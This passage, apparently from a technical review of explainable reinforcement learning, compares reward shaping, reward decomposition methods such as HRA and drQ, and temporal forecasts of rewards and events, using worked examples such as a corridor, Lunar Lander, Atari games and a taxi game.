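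Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that learns from the shaped reward with one that learns from the original reward but starts with action values based on the potential. It shows that the two agents make the same updates throughout learning, and that for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Yet their instant rewards differ, and so would their reward maps. This is the reverse of the corridor example, where two agents had the same maps but behaved differently.

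### A potential that looks ahead

Shaping can also make the instant reward informative. Let Φ be the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return the agent can obtain from each state. With γ = 0.9, the start of the corridor has a value of 5.90, and the state after picking up the key has a value of 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56.

| Move | Original reward | Φ before | Φ after | Shaped reward |
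|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the coin | 1 | 5.90 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 5.90 = −4.90 |
| Right, to the key | 0 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 0 + 0.9 × 6.56 − 5.90 = 0 |
| Final move, at the door | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The instant rewards now rank the moves correctly. In general, the expected shaped reward is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), the action's value minus the best action's value. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Lu and colleagues used a closely related number, the gap between the best and second-best action values, to identify the critical states that most needed an explanation. In the corridor, that gap is 4.90.

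The shaped rewards also distinguish the two agents. If we compute Φ with the short-sighted agent's γ of 0.5, the start has a value of 1, the move to the coin earns 0 and the move to the key earns −0.69. The argument about two agents no longer applies, because the shaped reward now depends on the agent's discount factor. But we need the optimal value function to compute this reward, and anyone who has that function can compare the actions without a reward map.

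The recipe would still fail for the move to the right, because that move now earns 0 and the regions' shares have to add up to 0. The map for the move to the left, which the agent rejected, is more useful. It would most naturally give the coin 1 and the key −5.90, so the reason for going right appears there as the loss from leaving the key behind. The 10 points at the door also no longer appear in the rewards, because the agent already expected them.

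A rough potential can be enough to rank actions. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues on a grid where every step earns −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. With it, a step that brings the agent closer earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and a step that takes it further away earns −2.25, instead of −1 for both. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and one of the potentials depended only on how many it had collected. If the direct route to the goal takes about 20 steps, picking up a flag earns 3 under this potential and every other step still earns −1. A reward map could mark the flag at the moment of pickup, but it couldn't explain the steps that led there.

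Jenner and Gleave simplify a learned reward by choosing potentials that make it sparse or smooth. If the reward is sparse, the maps for most single steps are empty. They also caution that shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find, so two rewards with the same best policy may still produce agents that behave differently after training.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, redistribute the original reward over the run. They compare the idea to a business that repairs watches and sells them. Suppose a watch sells for 100, the repair costs 70 now and delivery costs 40 later. Judging by the sale price and repair cost alone, the owner would expect a profit of 30, but the business loses 10 after delivery. If the owner adds the average delivery cost to the repair cost in advance, no future costs remain, and the immediate figure is enough to decide whether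 to repair the watch.

RUDDER does this for an agent by crediting each step with the change it causes in the expected return. RUDDER assumes no discounting, so in the corridor the move to the right receives the full 10 and all later steps receive 0, including the one at the door. The move to the left receives 1. The recipe would then have 10 points to distribute over the observation for the move to the right, and the key would be the natural region to receive them. A redistributed reward is closer to the re-engineered reward that Guo and colleagues describe than the usual split into parts is.

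However, the redistributed reward generally depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so the current observation may not contain everything that accounts for it. RUDDER also has to learn which steps deserve the credit. A model that predicts the return of a whole run could use only the last state, where the door is open, and give no credit to the step towards the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away.

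### When the instant reward is enough

The conditions under which the instant reward suffices follow from the definition of the action value. Let r(s, a) be the expected instant reward of action a, and F(s, a) the expected value of the state it leads to. The difference between two actions a and b is

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = [r(s, a) − r(s, b)] + γ[F(s, a) − F(s, b)]

The instant reward gives the whole difference if the last term is 0, which happens in four cases:

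- **The problem has one step.** Nothing follows the action, so F is 0. An example is a program that shows each visitor one advertisement and earns a reward for a click, provided that its choice has no effect on later visitors.
- **The discount factor is 0.** The agent ignores the future, whatever it holds.
- **All actions have equal futures.** If the agent can pick up a coin worth 1 or a coin worth 2 and the game then sends it back to the same place, only the coins matter.
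- **The reward already contains the future.** Shaping with the optimal value function makes the value of every state 0 for an agent that acts optimally, and RUDDER's redistribution aims to make the expected future reward 0.

The instant reward can also rank two actions correctly when their futures differ, as long as the difference is smaller than the gap in instant reward or favours the same action. For the short-sighted agent in the corridor, the coin gives 1 more instant reward than the key, while the key's future rewards are worth only 0.31 more than the coin's. With a γ of 0.9, the key's future rewards are worth 5.90 more, so the instant reward favours the wrong action.

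A reward map doesn't show whether any of these conditions holds. Unless the problem obviously has one step or the discount factor is 0, the user has to estimate each action's future value to find out, and the map omits that information. Explanations based on action values, or on predictions of when rewards will arrive, provide it directly.

The conditions also apply to expected rewards, whereas the recipe divides the reward that the agent actually received. In a one-step game, for example, the agent might choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in four. The gamble is better because its average reward is 2.5, but three times out of four the agent receives 0 and the map is blank.

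Even if the instant reward ranks the actions correctly, the region with the largest share may not be the reason for the choice. Suppose a one-step game has a lamp that gives a reward of 5 whatever the agent does, and two buttons that give 1 and 2. The agent presses the better button and receives 7. A top-1 rule selects the lamp as the reason, although the lamp did not affect the decision. Subtracting the map of the rejected action removes the lamp and leaves the two buttons. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for action values in their irrigation task, where pests reduce the expected yield but don't affect how much water the policy should use.

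## Do separate action values for each kind of reward bring the future back in?

In the corridor, the far-sighted agent's action value for the move to the key, 5.90, includes the later 10 points but doesn't show where they come from. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that swerves. A user can't tell from a single action value whether the agent is steering towards the goal or away from an obstacle. They therefore train agents with a separate action value for each type of reward.

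### From a split reward to a split forecast

The method starts from a reward that a designer has written as a sum of named components. The action value then splits in the same way, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σ_c r_c,ₜ] = Σ_c E[Σₜ γᵗ r_c,ₜ] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here r_c,ₜ is the reward in component c, t steps from now. Q_c(s, a) is the component action value, the return to expect in component c alone. In the corridor, with one component for the coin and one for the door, the values are:

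| Agent | Move | Coin | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | Right | 0 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| γ = 0.5 | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| γ = 0.5 | Right | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The component action values show that the far-sighted agent goes right to reach the door. Unlike reward maps, they also differ between the two agents, so they can help explain why the agents choose differently.

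The equation holds only if every component action value refers to the same policy. This is always true in the corridor, because the agent has no decisions to make after its first move. In most problems it has many more, and the learning algorithm determines which future decisions each component action value is based on.

### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms. After each step from state s to state s′, all three move every component a little towards a target, with a learning rate α:

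Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

They differ only in the next action a′ that they plug into the target.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ | What Q_c then estimates |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The best action for component c alone | The return in c if the agent cared only about c |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | The return in c of the exploring agent |
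| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest sum over all components | The return in c of the agent that acts on the sum |

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows the effect of this choice. An agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose goal 1 gives a reward of 10 and goal 2 a reward of 8, γ is 0.9, and the drSARSA agent picks a random action one time in ten. Each cell gives the values for goal 1 and goal 2, and their sum.

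| Action | HRA | drSARSA | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Wait | 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 | 8.66 + 0.25 = 8.91 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

HRA calculates the goal 1 component as if the agent would go to goal 1 after waiting, and the goal 2 component as if it would go to goal 2. Each number is correct for an agent with only that goal, but no agent can collect both rewards. The HRA agent counts both, so it waits, finds itself in the same state and waits again. It never receives a reward, so the correct component values of waiting under its own policy are both 0. An explanation based on the HRA values would give the user two false reasons for waiting.

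Laroche and colleagues call such states attractors. In their maze game Pac-Boy, where a character collects fruit and avoids ghosts, an agent trained this way with a γ of 0.9 went to the centre and stood still until a ghost came too close. With a γ of 0.4, it played almost optimally. Lowering γ to 0.4 also discourages waiting in the example with two goals, because waiting is then worth only 0.4 × 18 = 7.2.

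Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues designed HRA to help agents learn faster, not to explain their decisions (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). A component that depends on one fruit is easier to learn than the value of a whole board. They acknowledge that the summed values are generally not those of the best policy, but their agent still beat human scores in Ms. Pac-Man. On a fruit-collecting task, they got the best results by estimating each component for an agent that moves at random, in which case the components correctly add up to the value of moving at random.

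The flaw in drSARSA is smaller. In the table, waiting gets 0.25 for goal 2 because the exploring agent occasionally goes there by accident. Developers usually switch exploration off after training, and the agent then never goes to goal 2. Exploring less during training doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn them.

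### What the theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from an algorithm that Kok and Vlassis published in 2004 for teams of agents. They prove that each component Q_c converges, with probability 1, to its true action value under the optimal policy. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly.

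The sum of the components follows ordinary Q-learning, so existing proofs cover it. Laroche and colleagues had also already shown that the same rule reaches the optimal policy if every component has access to the full state. The individual components are harder to analyze because the best overall action can change during learning, which changes every component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates, the rule becomes a contraction, meaning that it keeps shrinking the remaining error. It leaves only the correct component values unchanged.

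The theorem applies to agents that store a separate number for every state and action. It doesn't cover neural networks or agents whose training stopped early. It also doesn't uniquely determine the components when two actions tie. If both goals were worth 10, the agent could settle on either, and the components for waiting would be 9 and 0 or 0 and 9, depending on its choice.

For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues built drDQN, a neural version that chooses the next action in the same way. RD2, which learns its components instead of getting them from a designer, also chooses it this way, according to Zhang and colleagues.

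### Comparing two actions

A list of component action values can be misleading on its own, because a large value may be the same for every action, like the reward from the lamp in the game with two buttons. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ by subtracting one list from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

They call the result a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart with one bar per component. Anything that both actions earn equally cancels out. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a long road to a short cut, with these differences:

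| Goal | Damage | Fuel | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +3 | −2 | −5 | +2 |

The +3 for damage means that the robot expects to lose 3 fewer points to damage on the long road.

With many components, a user can get lost in the bars. The minimal sufficient explanation keeps only as many as the preference needs, in four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of the negative differences. This is the disadvantage d of the chosen action, here 2 + 5 = 7.
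2. Find the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs d, taking the largest first. The goal alone gives 6, which is too little. The goal and damage together give 9, so the positive reasons are {goal, damage}.
3. Leave out the smallest of these reasons. The rest is the just-insufficient advantage v, here 9 − 3 = 6.
4. Find the smallest set of negative reasons that outweighs v. Time alone gives 5, which is too little. Time and fuel give 7, so the negative reasons are {time, fuel}.

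The user needs to see both positive reasons because the long road is worse on time and fuel, and its advantage on the goal alone would not have outweighed these negative reasons.

In this example the procedure keeps all four bars, so it doesn't shorten the explanation. If the goal difference were +8, it would outweigh the disadvantage on its own. The just-insufficient advantage would then be 0, which the time difference alone would outweigh, so the explanation would include only the goal and time. When every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty, since the chosen action is better in every respect. Taken literally, their formula would still keep one positive reason, because the kept reasons must sum to more than 0 and an empty set sums to 0.

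The number of reasons in an explanation also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the +8 for the goal came from two components of +4 each, the explanation would have to include both, even though the robot and its decision would be the same.

### Gold that the agent never collects

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural versions of the three algorithms on Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate the correct component values. The agent moves north, south, east or west. It loses 10 points at a cliff and gains 10 for gold bars, 1 for one treasure chest and 15 for another. It also loses points at a monster, 20 in the paper's text but 2 in a caption. An episode ends at a cliff, a monster or a treasure.

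Both drQ and drSARSA learned the optimal policy, which goes along the cliffs to the larger treasure, but HRA did not. Throughout training, the researchers calculated the exact component values of each agent's current policy and compared them with the learned ones. The average error of drQ and drSARSA fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. This test is more informative than the game score because it measures whether the values shown to the user are right.

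In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for each move as drQ did, but it also predicted a gold reward for the three moves that don't end the episode. It had learned the gold component as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the treasure component as if the agent would go straight to the treasure. Moving up would have ended the episode with only the treasure, so its total value was lower than that of moving into the wall. This is the same problem as in the example with two goals, and the gold bar in the chart represents gold that the agent never collects.

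This account concerns other components, so the monster's two values don't affect it, but anyone reproducing the experiment would have to choose one of them.

### The lander and its shaping rewards

Lunar Lander is a standard simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. The agent loses 100 points for a crash and earns 100 for a safe landing. It also loses points for using fuel, counted separately for the main and side engines. The rest is a shaping reward, which Juozapaitis and colleagues divided into four components for the craft's angle, contact between its legs and the ground, distance from the landing pad and speed.

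The agents trained with drQ and drSARSA landed safely. But when the researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the speed and distance components. They found the same pattern for other decisions and concluded that the shaping reward almost entirely determined the policy, while crashes and landings hardly mattered.

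An agent can depend heavily on the landing bonus and still have a short bar for landing, because each action value assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after the action. If the agent does nothing for one step and then flies well, it will probably still land, so the expected landing bonus is nearly the same for both actions and its bar is close to 0.

Potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, shifts all action values in a state equally, so each of its bars would be 0. The long shaping bars therefore also show that the lander's shaping reward does not meet the conditions for this equal shift or that the agent's estimates are wrong. A developer would want to know about either.

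The HRA agent crashed, either by flying out of the frame or by toppling over. Its bars showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because of the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. A crash ends the episode and therefore these penalties, and HRA had trained each of their components without taking the penalty for crashing into account.

The components also revealed a bug that would have been hard to find in the total, where a positive value would have looked normal. Some of HRA's estimates for penalties were large and positive, which cannot be right for a reward that is never above 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the procedure that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam pushed some estimates slightly above 0, and later updates built on those estimates and amplified the error.

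The method's inventors ran these case studies in two small environments and aimed them at experts who debug agents. Later user studies examined whether the bars help other people.

### Predicting events instead of rewards

Reward components are sometimes too coarse to explain much. In a strategy game with a single reward for winning, there is only one component, and its bar would merely show that the agent expects its chosen action to win more often. The agents of Lin, Lam and Fern, which predict the future totals of features chosen by a designer, avoid this problem because the features don't have to be rewards. The researchers call the design an embedded self-prediction model:

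Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F(s, a) is the list of predicted feature totals under the agent's own policy, and C is a neural network that turns the list into an action value. The predictions are embedded, meaning that the agent chooses its action using only them. Reward decomposition is the special case where the features are the reward components and C adds up their predicted totals.

The agent learns C and the predictions together. It trains C on rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning, and each prediction on the feature's current value plus the discounted prediction for the next state. As in drQ, the next action is the one with the highest overall value. Lin, Lam and Fern prove that a table-based version reaches the optimal policy, with predictions as accurate as desired, if the features carry enough information and the agent updates its targets rarely enough.

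Since C need not be a sum, subtracting the predictions no longer shows how much each one contributed to the choice. The explanation uses integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's and averages the gradient of C along the way. The contribution of feature i is this average multiplied by the difference in the feature:

contribution of i = Δᵢ × (average of ∂C/∂xᵢ)

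Suppose an agent values an action at the number of soldiers it will have times the number of rounds they will survive. It predicts 3 soldiers for 2 rounds after the chosen action and 1 soldier for 1 round after the rejected one, so the values are 6 and 1. Along the path, the gradient for soldiers is the number of rounds, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for rounds is the number of soldiers, which averages 2. The 2 extra soldiers therefore contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the 1 extra round contributes 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to the difference of 5 between the values. The procedure for minimal sufficient explanations can then select the most important contributions.

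Lin, Lam and Fern tested the design on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that send soldiers along two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. Over ten training runs per agent, the new agents scored as well as standard ones in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 features consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100 per cent, while a standard agent with the same network but no training on the features never learned the game.

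The most useful explanations were those of the agent's mistakes. In Cart Pole, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was close to the right edge, and the main reason in the explanation was the cart's position. When the researchers mirrored the situation, the agent pushed left again, towards the nearby left edge. This time the only reason in the explanation was keeping the pole upright, so the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

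In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had enough money to stop a large attack in the bottom lane, but it bought only one building there and lost. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a defence would work but gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. Its training opponent had apparently never beaten it with such an attack, so the researchers recommended training against more varied opponents. A map of instant reward could not have revealed this problem, because the agent made its choice before anyone had won or lost.

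Lin, Lam and Fern call their explanations sound because the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two action values. This guarantees that the explanation accounts for the agent's calculation, but not that the agent's predictions are correct. They checked the predictions separately against simulated games and found small errors by the end of training.

### Turning a component down

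Reward difference explanations are still in use. Saulières lists several later works that combine decomposed action values with other kinds of explanation. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for network engineers, presents drQ and both forms of explanation. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024), Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues applied them to agents that set the data rates of virtual-reality video on a 5G network. Of the three reward components, the one for successfully delivered data packets contributed most to good performance, ahead of delay and data rate.

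*TalkToAgent* takes a trained agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, simulates what happens after an action, and adds up each reward component along the way. The agent doesn't need to have been trained with separate components. Since the simulated agent follows its actual policy, HRA's error can't arise, but the method needs a good simulator.

Some researchers use the components to change an agent's behaviour as well as to explain it. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. Other players can challenge a claim, and a player caught lying loses a card. The reward has four components: 10 points for winning, and 1 each for a successful lie, a successful challenge and provoking a mistaken challenge. The agent multiplies each component action value by a weight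 m_c, and the list of weights is called the mask:

chosen action = the action with the highest Σ_c m_c Q_c(s, a)

One agent trained with a weight of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, so it learned the lying component but didn't use it. Keane and colleagues then changed the weight for lying without further training and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. At a weight of 1, it lied up to 70 per cent of the time, and its win rate fell as the weight increased. At negative weights, lying dropped almost to zero with little effect on the win rate. Changing the weight changed the behaviour in the expected direction, which is stronger evidence than a bar chart that the component had captured something about lying.

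The training results are less clear. Keane and colleagues report that two agents, one trained to win and lie and the other to win and challenge, each earned most of their reward from the two components they were trained on. Their table of rewards late in training shows the reverse for lies and challenges. Swapping the two column headings would make the numbers match the text.

Changing the weights also brings back a mild form of HRA's problem. The lying component estimates how many successful lies will follow under the agent's original policy. The new weights change that policy, so the component values no longer describe the agent that is playing. Keane and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't help because it covers only the weighted sum, not a component that had a weight of 0 in training.

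The component rewards only successful lies, so a negative weight penalises a lie more if it will probably work than if it will probably fail. The component also counts future lies, so the weight penalises an honest move that makes later lies easier, too.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses weights in a similar way to assess players' decisions. It predicts the future totals of tactical features from recorded play and multiplies them by weights, which an analyst can change to see how the same actions would rank under another tactical preference. The predictions still assume everyone continues to play as in the recordings, so a team that adopted the new tactics could get different results.

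### What a bar leaves out

Component action values include future reward, but only in categories that someone has named beforehand. If the designer of the corridor had put the coin and the door into one component called "points", the explanation would be a single bar of 4.90. Lin, Lam and Fern argue that many applications already have meaningful features and that better explanations are worth the effort of supplying more. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues also found that the computation required by their basic design grows in proportion to the number of components, and they reduced it by letting the components share most of a network.

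The bars don't mark any part of the observation either. In the corridor, the door component gives the reason for going right, but a user couldn't learn from the chart that the key opens the door. A separate saliency map for each component, as in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, would mark regions, but it cannot divide the forecast reward among the objects it will come from.

Each component also combines everything that may happen into one number. With a γ of 0.9, a door component of 5.90 could mean 10 points in five steps, 5.90 points immediately or a 59 per cent chance of 10 points immediately. A component near 0 could mean that nothing will happen, or that a loss of 5 now will be followed by a gain with a discounted value of 5. Someone deciding whether to interrupt a robot would see the same bar length for very different forecasts.

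## Can an explanation show when the reward will come?

An action value adds up rewards that may arrive at very different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each, one after another. If it flies up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end of the route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two action values are 3.52 and 3.26, and nothing in these numbers tells a user that one route pays steadily and the other all at once. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces the single number with a list:

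| Move | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | In 3 steps | In 4 steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

### A forecast for each step

For every action, the agent's network outputs N + 1 numbers instead of one. The first N are the expected discounted rewards of single steps, and the last covers everything after them:

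qᵢ(s, a) = E[γⁱ rₜ₊ᵢ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a] for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

q_N(s, a) = E[γᴺ rₜ₊_N + γᴺ⁺¹ rₜ₊_N₊₁ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The numbers in the list add up to the ordinary action value, so the agent can choose its actions as before. The first entry, q₀, is the expected instant reward and the only entry that the recipe explains.

Training the list is harder than defining it. Towers and colleagues first added up the entries and trained only the sum, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the entries didn't converge to the right forecasts. This is the problem of the split reward again, since many different lists have the same sum. They therefore gave each entry its own target. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the targets are:

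target₀ = r

targetᵢ = γ qᵢ₋₁(s′, a*) for i = 1, …, N − 1

target_N = γ [q_N₋₁(s′, a*) + q_N(s′, a*)]

Here a* is the action with the highest sum in s′, and the loss is the average squared difference between the entries and their targets. The targets shift the next state's list by one place, because a reward four steps away from the next state is five steps away from the current one. The last two entries merge because the list has a fixed length.

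In the corridor with the coin and the key, suppose γ is 0.9 and N is 6. Once the agent has the key, its list has 6.56 in the entry for four steps ahead and 0 everywhere else. The target for the move to the key shifts this number by one place and multiplies it by 0.9, which gives 5.90 in the entry for five steps ahead. Dividing by 0.9⁵ removes the discount, so the user can see that the reward is 10 points and is five steps away. If N were 3, the 5.90 would fall into the last entry, and the user would know only that the reward is at least three steps away.

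A longer list needs more network outputs, so Towers and colleagues also let each entry cover a group of w steps. With two groups of two steps, the drone's list becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81 for flying down and 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up. However, the user can no longer tell in which of a group's two steps a coin arrives.

### What the forecasts cost and what they show

Towers and colleagues had their agents learn from published agents for three Atari games rather than from scratch. Each new agent first learned from 1 million steps of the published agent's stored experience and then played 4 million steps itself, with a penalty for departing from the published agent's choices. The table gives the scores from one run with an N of 25, with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, as they are for the agents.

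| Game | Original agent | New agent with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The higher scores aren't evidence that forecasting helps, because the new agents also had additional training. But forecasting did no obvious harm, and neither longer lists nor larger groups lowered the scores much in the other runs. Training slowed by only about 10 per cent, from 274 to 248 steps per second, partly because the predecessor's network had to run alongside the new one. However, the forecasts describe the new agent, not the original. The new agent's action values were close to the original's on average, but a developer investigating a particular mistake would still have to check that the new agent makes it too.

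With an N of 40, the forecasts for one Space Invaders frame showed a reward every eight or nine steps, and those for a Breakout frame showed one about every 15 steps. These intervals make sense because a player can only shoot aliens or break bricks every so often. Clipping turns every positive reward into 1, so Towers and colleagues read each expected reward as the probability of getting one. In Space Invaders, the forecasts gave high probabilities for rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread the fourth reward over steps 30 to 40.

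Clipping also removes information. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot and a ghost both count as 1, so the list cannot show whether a predicted reward is a dot or a ghost. Without clipping, the forecasts usually cannot be read as probabilities, because each one combines the size of a reward with its probability.

A spread-out forecast can also leave it unclear whether any reward will come. Suppose four neighbouring steps each have an expected reward of 0.25. The agent may be certain of getting exactly one reward and unsure only of the step. Or it may have an independent 25 per cent chance of a reward at each step, in which case it gets nothing about a third of the time. The forecast is the same in both cases because it gives only a separate average for each step, not how the steps depend on each other.

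The lists are most useful for comparing two actions. In a Seaquest frame, Towers and colleagues subtracted the forecasts for doing nothing from those for firing. The difference had a positive spike followed by a negative one, and then stayed near zero. Firing now earns the reward sooner, but an agent that waits will probably fire a moment later and collect it anyway. In a bar chart of total values, the two spikes would almost cancel, so the choice would look unimportant and readers couldn't see why.

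### The ball and the bricks

Each forecast is a separate output of the network, so each can have its own saliency map. Towers and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the network's first image-processing layer and compared the maps for the rewards they label t + 1 and t + 40 in Breakout. The t + 1 map concentrated on the ball, while the t + 40 map gave more weight to the bricks. This matches what a player would expect, because by then the ball will have moved but most of the bricks will still be there.

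The labels don't quite match the formula, whose single-step entries run from t to t + 39 when N is 40. If the labels start at 1, the map for t + 1 shows the expected instant reward and is strictly a reward map. In that case, the bricks gain importance only in the map that the recipe leaves out.

In a second frame, from the middle of an episode, the map for t + 40 also gave more weight to the bricks. In a third, from the end of an episode, the ball's role was reversed, and it was prominent in the map for t + 40 but not in the map for t + 1. Towers and colleagues write that the reason is unclear.

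One possible cause is the scaling of the maps. The paper normalises the importance values, so if the agent expected almost no reward at t + 1 in that frame, the map may have magnified tiny gradients. Another is that few bricks may be left late in an episode, so that whether the ball hits one 40 steps later depends on its path. Publishing the unscaled values would help to test the first idea. Until then, the evidence that near rewards depend on the ball and distant ones on the bricks is weak, because two frames fit that explanation and one contradicts it.

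### Forecasting events for an existing policy

Users may care about more than points. A passenger in a self-driving taxi would rather know whether it will run out of fuel than how its expected reward changes over time. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast any quantity o that one can calculate from a single step:

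O_h(s, a) = E[o_h | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, policy π]

O_h is the expected outcome h steps after the decision. If o is the reward, O_h is an undiscounted entry in the list above. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability that the event happens at that step. The method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, trains a separate explainer for each outcome and does not change the agent.

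The explainer learns fixed-horizon totals. Q_h is the expected sum of the outcomes over h steps, starting with the current one, and Q₀ is 0. After each step from s to s′ with outcome o, the explainer updates every horizon:

Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α [o + γ Q_h₋₁(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a)]

The action a′ is the one that the policy would choose in s′. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the outcome of a single step:

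O_h(s, a) = [Q_h₊₁(s, a) − Q_h(s, a)] / γʰ

In the corridor, with the reward as the outcome and γ set to 1, the total for moving right is 0 for horizons of one to five steps and 10 for a horizon of six, so the 10 points arrive five steps after the decision.

Each total depends only on the total for the next shorter horizon. Ruggeri and colleagues use this to prove that the totals converge. The one-step total is an average of observed outcomes, so it converges first, followed by the two-step total, and so on. Like the proof for drQ, this one covers only table-based learning under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

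The action that led to s′ doesn't have to be the policy's own choice, so the explainer can learn from exploratory play what would follow an action that the agent never takes. It needs this to compare the chosen action with a rejected one. Single-step outcomes can also be learned directly in this way, because the outcome five steps from now is also the outcome four steps from the next state. The shifted targets of Temporal Reward Decomposition rely on this and also work with exploratory data. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that nobody could learn these outcomes directly and that subtraction is necessary.

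### A taxi that may run out of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a small taxi game. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off, and loses 1 point per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel. One time in ten, the taxi gets stuck in traffic and uses the fuel without moving. The researchers trained explainers for six events (drop-off, pick-up, refuelling, running out of fuel, traffic and movement) with a horizon of 30 steps.

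They then compared two situations that differed only by one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the forecast showed a pick-up after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, the taxi would probably refuel between steps 4 and 12, and the pick-up would not come before step 18. No single action value would have shown this threshold in the policy. The forecasts also showed a risk that the taxi starting with 10 units would run out of fuel around step 10. A developer who finds this risk too high could raise the penalty for running out.

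In another state, the policy preferred driving south to driving east. After a move south, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7 without refuelling, but it had about a 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6. This is close to the chance of at least one traffic delay in the route's six moves (1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47), so the taxi apparently had no fuel to spare. After a move east, it would refuel first. The risk of running out of fuel was similar on both routes, but the eastern one was longer, and by step 29 the expected return was clearly higher for going south.

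An earlier method showed the user only the most likely future. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can ignore a large share of what might happen. In this example, it could easily show a taxi that arrives safely and leave out a risk of nearly one in two.

The game is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the forecasts for every state that came up in 10,000 episodes. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 or less. The largest errors, averaged over ten runs, were much bigger:

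| Event | Largest error for the policy's own actions | Largest error for other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Movement | 0.28 | 0.78 |

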